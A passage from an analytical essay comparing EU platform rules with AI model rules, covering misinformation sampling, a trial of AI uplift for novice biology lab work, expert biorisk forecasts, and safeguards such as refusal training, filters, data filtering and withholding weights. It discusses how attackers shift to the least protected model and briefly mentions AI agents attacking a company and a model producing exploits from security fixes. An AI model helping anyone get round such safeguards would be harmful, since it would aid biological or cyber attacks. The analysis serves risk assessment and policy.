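| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | 4.1% |

These figures are shares of posts on five contested topics, so they do not mean that a quarter of all TikTok posts are false. The intervals cover sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not the effect of the keywords. About half the keywords were either ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam", which may have raised the figures. Comparisons between platforms are probably more reliable than the figures for each platform, since the researchers used the same keywords on all six.

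The study can also detect changes over time. In the first measurement, in spring 2025, the figure was about 20% for TikTok and 8.5% for YouTube. Both rose within months, while Facebook, X and Instagram stayed broadly stable. A platform that claimed in its yearly risk assessment to have reduced misinformation would have to explain a rise like TikTok's.

Severity is harder to measure. The claim that lemon detoxifies the body and the claim that essential oils cure cancer each count as one false post, although the cancer claim is much more likely to lead to someone's death. Prevalence can even be a poor guide to which platform is worse. Facebook's figure is about twice Instagram's, but health claims make up about 80% of the false posts on Instagram and only about half on Facebook. False health claims therefore account for similar shares of the posts studied on each platform, roughly 6% on Instagram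 and 7.5% on Facebook. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would also need to know how many viewers believed a claim and acted on it.

The platforms have better data than the researchers had. Science Feedback and its partners used the DSA's data-access rules to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube let the researchers collect posts through their programming interfaces. The researchers relied on search functions and outside tools for the other three.

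### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For the pathogen risk, researchers can test whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, which is one step in the chain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind of uplift. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

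The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

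Of the 77 people with models, 4 managed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

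There were some signs that the model helped. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added later, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

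Computer-based tests give a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed.

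One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which text can't easily teach. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this when they reviewed the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, and they also found that 2026 models were more accurate. The reassuring result might hold for years if lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, but it may already be out of date if bad advice was a large part of the problem.

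The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could lead it to overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could work for more than eight weeks and become better at using the models than the participants were. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

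In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial says such evidence is hard to keep current. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The researcher proposes running about two such trials a year to check whether cheaper tests are reliable. That should be enough if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, but it doesn't work for an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

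### Asking experts for the missing probability

A trial of beginners measures only one step towards an epidemic, so someone still has to estimate the probability of one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

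The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The 0.3% covers human-caused epidemics in general, so the part of the estimate that concerns AI is the increase of 1.2 percentage points.

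To check experts' judgement, the same institute asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists did worst, with a median prediction of 40%. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how fast models would improve on written tests and overestimated how much that improvement would help a beginner in a laboratory.

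Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the result and asked again for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters' estimates varied widely around the median. Before they knew the result, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. For an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, that range means between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The spread narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

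*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates expected deaths in a scenario where AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. All the forecasts behind the figure were highly uncertain, so it is best read as an illustration of how much expected harm can result from a small increase in the probability of a catastrophe.

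### When is a risk acceptable?

The DSA doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation, so a platform has to consider whether the benefits of doing more would justify the drawbacks. Suppose the video app could cut its victims from 1,000 a year to 600 by showing fewer diet videos in a row. It could reach 590 by also hiding every video about eating disorders, including those in which former patients encourage others to seek help. Preventing ten more people from becoming ill would probably not justify hiding the former patients' videos. With either approach, the app would stay open and some users would still become ill.

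Developers that follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must decide whether to go ahead with a model. Commitment 3 requires them to gather information, test the model, work out how the harm might happen, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. The estimate can be a number or a label, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity. Such labels can hide the main disagreement, because 0.005% and 1% could both reasonably count as unlikely.

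Under Commitment 4, the developer compares the result of its risk assessment with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. The developer can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall it.

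Basing the tiers on capabilities partly avoids the problem of the quiet decade, since a developer can test for a capability before any disaster occurs. But much then depends on the safety margin. If a model reached a tier by doubling a beginner's chance of completing the core laboratory tasks, the trial's central estimate of 0.79 would be well below the tier, but the upper end of the interval, 2.62, would be above it. A cautious developer would treat the tier as reached, while a less cautious one could cite the same trial to conclude that it hadn't been. The Code requires the margin to reflect uncertainties, including weak testing and later improvements to the model, but doesn't specify how large it must be. Each company also chooses its own tiers, which it must justify to the AI Office.

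The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Anthropic reasoned similarly under its own safety policy, as Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes. In one test, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet. The test didn't measure practical skill or access to materials, and Anthropic calls biological risk unlikely but potentially very damaging. It still added protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Platforms, by contrast, usually act on harm they have already found.

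### Should catastrophes count for more?

The multiplication treats a million victims at once as equal to 1,000 victims a year for a thousand years. There is good reason to doubt this, because the slower harm can be stopped early. If the video app's managers discover after three years that the feed makes people ill, they can change it, and about 3,000 people will have been harmed. A developer that learns about its mistake from an epidemic can't recall the pathogen. Individual harm from the app may be just as permanent, since some people die of eating disorders, but society can still learn from the mistake and correct the design. Irreversibility is already a factor under both Recital 79 of the DSA and the Code.

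A million simultaneous victims would also overwhelm hospitals, so people with unrelated illnesses would die too. Those additional deaths are a reason to raise the severity estimate, but an assessor who has already counted them shouldn't count them again by giving the catastrophe extra weight.

Another reason is that some disasters follow a "heavy-tailed" pattern, in which very large events are rare but account for much of the total harm. The invented figures below show an extreme case, in which events become ten times larger at each step but only five times rarer.

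| Victims per event | Yearly chance | Expected victims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2,500 | 400 |
| 10 million | 1 in 12,500 | 800 |

More than half of the 1,500 expected victims come from the rarest event. Events with 100,000 victims or more account for 1,400 of the 1,500, but a century of records has a 78% chance of containing none of them. An assessor who relied on past averages would badly underestimate the danger. This argument supports a better calculation of expected harm, but only irreversibility supports giving catastrophes more weight than that calculation does.

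Critics can object that speculative figures will draw attention away from harm that people are already suffering. If someone claims that a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the formula gives 8,000 expected deaths a year. That is eight times the app's number of victims, and no study could confirm or refute the probability. Whoever imagines the largest disaster would always win the argument. Giving catastrophes extra weight would make this worse, and the forecasters' fivefold error about the laboratory trial is a reason to distrust such estimates.

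One reply is that ignoring a probability because it is uncertain amounts to setting it at zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, and argues that people should say so plainly without ending the inquiry there. The arithmetic of the quiet decade supports that view. Estimates of rare risks can also respond to evidence, as when the trial led forecasters to lower theirs. An assessor can refuse to count any catastrophe for which nobody can describe testable steps, which would exclude a bare claim about eight billion deaths but not the pathogen risk.

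Critics could rightly object that testing the first step provides little evidence about the last one. For the pathogen, the disagreement over probability is also larger than any plausible disagreement over how much weight to give the victims. Counting each victim of a catastrophe ten times would multiply the total by ten, while the middle half of the forecasters' first estimates spanned a factor of 200. If an assessment reports the whole range and applies any extra weight openly at the end, readers can see whether the conclusion depends mainly on the probability or the weight.

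It also helps to compare how much harm each measure would prevent, instead of how large each risk is. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the yearly chance of an epidemic to reach 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. They expected it to fall to 0.4% if developers made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, that reduction would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, which is similar to eliminating nearly all the harm from the video app. But mid-2025 models were far from giving non-experts this ability, so the measures would have prevented much less harm at the time.

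Crowding out is more of a problem within the AI Act than between the two laws. OpenAI's duty to test for biological risks doesn't reduce TikTok's duty to study its feed. But a single developer has to assess the pathogen risk under the Code and may leave out discrimination, which can be much cheaper to measure. If a recruitment model leads employers to reject 1% of applicants because of their ethnicity, 10,000 test applications would measure that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, by the same formula as for false posts. This would probably cost far less than the $1.9 million laboratory trial.

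## Controlling content and controlling capability

A company that finds an unacceptable risk has to reduce it, and can usually choose where to intervene in the chain of events that leads to harm. In the polling case, someone writes a post with the false date, the network stores it, the recommender system promotes it, voters see it, and some believe it and miss the vote. In the pathogen case, a developer trains a model on text that includes virology, an amateur gets access and asks for help, the model answers, and the amateur uses the answer in a laboratory.

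### Measures for platforms

Article 35(1) of the DSA lists eleven groups of measures. The compliance firm Prighter reproduces the full text in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A company can choose measures outside the list, but it must tailor its measures to the risks it has identified. Regulators must publish best practices every year, in documents such as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

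| Measure | Where it acts | Effect on the false election posts |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions | Before anyone posts | Some people don't post because the rules forbid it |
| Content moderation | After posting | The network removes the posts or blocks access to them |
| Ranking changes | Between posting and viewing | The recommender system shows the posts to fewer people |
| Advertising limits | Between payment and viewing | Nobody can pay to promote the posts |
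| User controls | At the point of viewing | A voter can ask to see fewer such posts |
| Labels and information | Between viewing and belief | The voter sees the correct date beside the post |

The other measures on the list, such as more testing or cooperation with other platforms, mostly make these faster or more accurate. Terms and conditions can stop a post from being created, but only if the user respects them. The rest deal with content that already exists. User controls also work only if people use them, which is partly why the Commission doubts that TikTok's screen-time tools are enough.

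### Measures for models

Commitment 5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers safety measures, and Commitment 6 covers security measures. In the pathogen case, the main measures act earlier in the chain than most platform measures do.

| Measure | Where it acts | Effect on the amateur's request |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before the model has the knowledge | The model can't explain the step from memory |
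| Protection of model weights | Before an outsider can run a copy | Nobody can steal the model and use it without the developer's controls |
| Staged access | Before the person can ask | Only vetted users can reach the most capable version |
| Refusal training | Between question and answer | The model has the knowledge but declines to give it |
| Input and output filters | Between question and answer | A separate program blocks the question or the answer |

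Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and changes only how the model responds, whereas data filtering aims to keep the knowledge out. Like the DSA's list, the Code's list of safety measures consists of examples. But the measures a signatory chooses must withstand attempts to defeat them and suit the way it plans to release the model.

### Early and late measures

A late measure can still prevent most of a dissemination harm. If a network demotes a false post after 10,000 people have seen it, and the post would otherwise have reached five million, it prevents 99.8% of the exposure. A filter against a capability hazard fails if it reacts after an amateur has read the dangerous answer, although banning the account may prevent the next question. Measures against capability hazards therefore have to work before the user receives the answer, and preferably before the model can produce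 it.

Companies also need to be able to undo their mistakes. A social network that wrongly demotes a true post can restore it within minutes, although a correction after polling day comes too late for that election. A developer can relax an overly strict output filter just as quickly. Data filtering is harder to undo, because the developer has to retrain the model, at least in part. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. This is a strong argument for staged access when the danger is uncertain, since a developer that withholds the weights for six months can still publish them later.

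### Five platforms and five models

Suppose five platforms each show the false polling date two million times, for a total of ten million exposures. If one platform halves its exposures and the other four do nothing, the total falls by 10%, to nine million. This reduction is the platform's share of all exposures (20%) multiplied by the size of its cut (50%). If each exposure reaches a different voter and one in 200 misses the vote as a result, missed votes fall from 50,000 to 45,000.

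Exposure adds up across platforms, but an attacker needs only one helpful model. Suppose five AI models are equally good at helping with a pathogen, and any one of them raises an amateur's chance of success from 2 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000. Four of the developers add safeguards that work perfectly. A determined attacker uses the fifth model and still has a 10 in 1,000 chance, so the four safeguards have achieved nothing against this person. If the fifth developer then adds the same safeguards, the whole uplift of 8 in 1,000 disappears.

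Both results are too simple because they ignore movement between platforms. Users may leave the first platform, for example if the feed with fewer sensational posts bores them. If 20% of them move to the other four, views of the false post on the first platform fall to 800,000, but the users who left see it 400,000 times elsewhere. The total is then 9.2 million, a reduction of 8% instead of 10%. The people behind the posts can also post more on the other four platforms. If this raises exposure there by 12.5%, it cancels the original reduction.

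Sharing can instead make a cut more powerful. Suppose every 100 viewers pass a post on to 90 new viewers, who pass it on to 81 more, and so on. The first 100 viewers then lead to a total audience of 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1,000. If a ranking change halves the number of new viewers each share brings, the total falls by 82%, to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 182.

The calculation for the models assumes that every attacker is persistent and well informed. Suppose instead that 100 people want help with a pathogen, and 20 start with each of the five models. Half of each group give up at the first refusal, while the others keep looking until they find the unprotected model. All 50 persistent people get help, but only ten of the other 50 do, because they started with the unprotected model. The safeguards on the other four models therefore reduce the number who get help from 100 to 60, or by 40%. Expected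 harm probably falls by less, because persistent people are also more likely to get through the laboratory work.

Real models also differ in their safeguards and capabilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison, so it resembles the less protected fifth model. But CAISI judged it significantly less capable of cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. An attacker who turns to the model with the weakest safeguards may therefore get less help.

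### An experiment with ranking

Independent evidence on platform measures is scarce. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that real-world experiments generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did without that cooperation in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* by using a browser extension that reordered posts on X. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

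During the American election campaign of summer 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. For the next seven, a language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility towards democracy or the opposing party, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as polarising. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

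The first group saw 91.2% fewer polarising posts than its control group. Afterwards, these participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 4.06. The group with extra polarising posts saw 23.1% more of them and felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to 3 and 3.6 years of ordinary change in American attitudes. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

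Ranking can therefore change how people feel, at least for a week. But the effect was not proportional to exposure: hiding nearly all the posts changed people's feelings about as much as adding a quarter more. The wide intervals and the different ways of selecting the posts may explain part of this, but the result is still a reason not to assume that halving exposure halves the harm. In the five-platform example, exposure falls by 10%, but missed votes might fall by more or less than that.

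The kind of ranking change also matters. Piccardi and colleagues cite earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which a simple chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. In their own study, participants didn't spend significantly less time on X when the extension hid polarising posts. However, the researchers had told them to use X every day, so the study was a poor test of whether users would move to another platform.

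### An experiment with training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model that anyone can download. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents on biology that someone could misuse. A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then checked these and returned the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

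The researchers then tested the models on questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, which was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

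But filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, though none of the combinations they tested withstood every attack. They also note that a person who has a search tool can find the information without the model, so the additional danger may be limited. This argument is weaker for amateurs, who may be able to find a scientific paper but need a model to explain it.

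The models in the study were small and far from the frontier, and the test measured factual knowledge instead of practical help in a laboratory. A much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering seems useful for reducing uplift, but this experiment can't show how much it would reduce the chance of an attack.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, including input and output filters. Depending on the type of risk, between 51% and 84% agreed that such filters would effectively reduce it. These figures measure agreement among experts, not the share of harm that the filters prevent. The survey assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well, and that competent regulators would oversee them.

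### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Data filtering matters especially for open-weight models because many other safeguards stop working once the weights are released. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives amateurs too much help. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can add a filter, suspend accounts or switch the model off, and the change reaches every user that day. If the developer has already published the weights, it can delete the download page, but existing copies will keep working and their owners can pass them on.

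The developer of the published model also can't see who is using those copies or add new filters to them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when the model has dangerous capabilities. Even if the Code requires a recall, a developer that has published its weights can only ask people to delete them.

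Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, adds that standardised tests run models in simpler software than the coding tools they were trained with.

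For cyberattacks, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later estimated, on 16 October 2026, that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months.

This delay gives safeguards on closed models some value even against a determined attacker. If the fifth model is six months behind the others, defenders with access to the best closed models have six months to find and fix software flaws before attackers can download a similarly capable model. That may be enough time to fix many of them, but it is very little time to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen.

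Some of these abilities are already publicly available. In a 29 October report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. Z.ai can make its next model safer, but it can't remove this ability from the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

Under Commitment 6, a developer's duty to protect a model's weights ends when it publishes them, since a thief would then gain nothing by stealing them. The commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that people can already download. If open models lag closed ones by four months, the developer of January's best closed model might be free of the duty by the summer. The exemption is sensible if the downloadable model is dangerous in the same ways, but the wording leaves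 open whether the closed model must be inferior in every capability or only overall.

### Where the contrast fails

A filter on a model's answers works much like content moderation. A program checks each answer and either shows it to the user or blocks it. The developer can make the filter stricter or more lenient, and like a moderator it will sometimes block harmless material and miss harmful material. But the filter checks an answer before its only reader sees it, while moderators often reach a post after thousands of people have read it.

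Platforms can also remove capabilities. Suppose a campaign against a vaccine pays to show false claims to worried parents. If the platform stops advertisers from selecting people by their interest in children's health, the campaign can no longer find those parents that way, and moderators don't have to judge its claims. The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake naked images of real people, also targets a capability. Age verification on a platform resembles staged access to a model, since both determine who can use a product before anyone misuses it.

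The difference between the five platforms and the five models doesn't follow the boundary between the two laws either. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish communications regulator, includes the sale of explosives and dangerous chemicals among the risks on large platforms. If four of five marketplaces remove their listings for an illegal explosive, a determined buyer will use the fifth, just as the attacker uses the fifth model.

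Some risks from models add up across users, as exposure to harmful content does on platforms. Suppose employers use five equally popular recruitment models, all with the same bias against one ethnic group. If one developer removes the bias, the number of applicants who suffer from it falls by 20%. No attacker is searching for the most biased model, so the improvement doesn't depend on the other four developers. Partial measures work well when the harm is spread across ordinary users, but badly when one person can cause it by using the least protected product once.

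### Free expression

Critics can object that these controls let companies, under pressure from a regulator, decide what people may say and read. Article 35 addresses this concern by requiring platforms to pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to share it, so the objection also applies to controls on models.

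Removing a post is the most direct restriction, because the post can no longer reach anyone on that service. Demoting it is milder. "We didn't remove anything," said Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, explaining that removal might raise concerns about censorship (Northeastern Global News, *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*). But a demoted author may lose most of the audience without knowing why, and readers may not notice either. In the experiment, 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

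The choice of what to demote is also political. One of the experiment's eight signs was opposition to cooperation between the parties, which is a lawful opinion and sometimes a reasonable one. A post needed at least three other signs before the extension moved it, but a platform could set a lower bar. Defenders can reply that every feed has some order, and that ranking by engagement isn't neutral. This is a good answer when a company chooses its own ranking, but less convincing when it demotes lawful political opinions for fear of a fine.

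Other platform measures avoid much of this problem. A platform that switches off autoplay, or gives more weight to a tap on "not interested", doesn't have to judge anyone's opinions. A label leaves the post in place and adds information, although someone still has to decide which posts need one. A platform should try these measures before it demotes or removes lawful speech.

When a model refuses a question, a student or scientist may lose useful information, though no author loses an audience. If dangerous questions are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous questions but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will block about ten dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99.9% of the blocked questions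 will be harmless.

Suppose a platform uses an equally accurate filter on a million posts, 15% of which are false, roughly the share Science Feedback found on Facebook in its study of contested topics. The filter would catch 148,500 false posts and 8,500 accurate ones, so only about 5% of the posts it caught would be accurate. But each mistake could matter more. The student can probably find a harmless answer in a textbook, but an author whose accurate post is removed just before an election can't later recover the readers it would have had.

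The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* encourages targeted methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine, and acknowledges that such methods take more technical work. Data filtering is blunt because it withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could partly remedy this by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database open only to trusted users. Those users would have to undergo vetting, which may be harder for a small laboratory than for a famous university.

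Filtering training data can also affect people outside the EU. A platform can rank posts differently for European users, but CSET thinks developers are unlikely to make separate frontier models for different jurisdictions because training them is so expensive. A researcher in Brazil might have to use a model trained on data filtered to satisfy European rules.

Withholding a model's weights restricts researchers and other companies the most. With open weights, they can run a model privately, adapt it and keep using it even if its developer loses interest. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same defences can stop millions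 of other attacks. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

These benefits are a good reason to publish the weights of most models, including many that give somewhat wrong or biased answers. They are a weaker reason when tests show that a model substantially helps amateurs with a pathogen. The developer could still give vetted researchers access to the weights, which would preserve part of the benefit and let it publish them later.

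## Intermediary liability and product safety as legal foundations

A platform mostly controls material its users supplied, while an AI developer controls a model it made itself. EU law has treated these two positions differently for decades. A social network is normally not liable for a user's libellous post until it learns about the post, but a factory that sells a toy with a loose battery is liable even if nobody there knew about the defect. The DSA developed from the rules for hosts, and the AI Act from the rules for manufacturers.

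### Hosts and their users' content

In 2000, the E-Commerce Directive gave internet companies three exemptions from liability for information that other people supply. The exemptions, now in Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA, cover companies that only transmit information, companies that briefly store copies to speed up transmission, and hosts. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts promptly once it does.

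Suppose a patient posts a false accusation of fraud against a dentist on a review site on Monday. The dentist complains on Wednesday, and the site removes the review that afternoon. The site owes no damages for those two days, although the patient may owe some. If the site ignores a clear complaint for a month, it loses its exemption from liability, but the dentist still has to show that national law makes the site liable.

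A rule that makes liability depend on knowledge could discourage hosts from looking for illegal content. Article 7 therefore lets them search for it in good faith without losing their liability exemption for that reason alone. Article 8 prevents authorities from ordering a host to monitor everything its users store. A company that had to check every post and was liable for every mistake would probably remove many lawful posts to be safe.

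The systemic-risk duties are separate from these rules. A network that removes every false election post as soon as it hears about it keeps its liability exemption, but it may still breach Articles 34 and 35 if its recommender system showed the posts to millions of voters before anyone complained. A network with an excellent risk assessment can still be liable for a single libel that it knowingly left up. The systemic-risk duties concern how the company designs and runs its own service, so they apply even though users wrote the posts.

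Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a company to look for risks, but under Article 8 it can't be required to monitor everything its users post. Sampling resolves most of this tension, because a social network can estimate how common false posts are without reading them all.

The hosting exemption applies only if the host stays fairly neutral. A company that gains knowledge of its users' content or control over it, for example by helping to write it, can lose the protection. It can be hard to say how much involvement is too much. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2025), a recommendation to the EU's Court of Justice on how to decide a case, concerns an Italian dispute about gambling advertisements in which Google had a partnership agreement with a user whose content it hosted.

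### The Russmedia judgment

The Court of Justice has also limited the exemption where personal data is involved. In the case described in *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces* (Wahl, 2026), an unknown person placed an advertisement on the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro that presented someone as offering sexual services. The victim sued the operator, Russmedia, which had removed the advertisement within an hour of the complaint. According to a Court of Justice press release (CJEU, 2025), a court in Cluj treated Russmedia as a mere host and found in its favour.

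On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the marketplace had duties of its own under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to PwC's *ECJ*, an operator must check whether the advertiser is the person described before it publishes an advertisement containing sensitive data. If not, it must check whether that person has explicitly consented, and refuse the advertisement if they haven't and no other GDPR exception applies. The hosting exemption doesn't protect the operator from claims that it broke these rules. Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes that the exemption is now in Article 6 of the DSA, so the ruling matters for current law.

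Lawyers disagree about how new the CJEU's Russmedia ruling is. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes it as a departure from long-standing case law. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principles in it, only a consistent combination of established ones. Both can be right, since the principles may be old but a marketplace that used to wait for complaints must now find advertisements with sensitive data before they appear. It can hardly do so without checking every advertisement, which in practice comes close to general monitoring. It is unclear how far the duty extends to social networks, where users publish far more material than on a marketplace.

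### Manufacturers and their products

The EU's product rules give manufacturers no comparable excuse. Since 2008, many of these rules have followed a common model, the New Legislative Framework, which covers products from toys to lifts. For a teddy bear, it works roughly like this:

- The law sets a general requirement, for instance that small parts must not come loose and choke a child.
- A technical standard turns this into a test, such as how hard someone must pull on the bear's eye without it coming off.
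- The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, meaning it checks and documents that the bear meets the requirements. For some products, an independent body must be involved.
- The manufacturer signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and puts the bear on sale.

A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. An authority that still considers the product dangerous must show why. It can then order the manufacturer to withdraw the product from sale or recall those already sold.

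The AI Act extends this procedure to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Carey calls the Act a "hybrid" because it combines product safety with the protection of fundamental rights. The chapter on general-purpose models keeps only part of the procedure.

| | Toy | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Manufacturer | Provider | Provider |
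| Intended purpose | Play | The use the provider specifies, such as screening applicants | None required |
| Presumption of conformity | From recognised standards | From recognised standards | From recognised standards, but not from the Code of Practice |
| Independent certification before sale | For some toys | For some systems | No |
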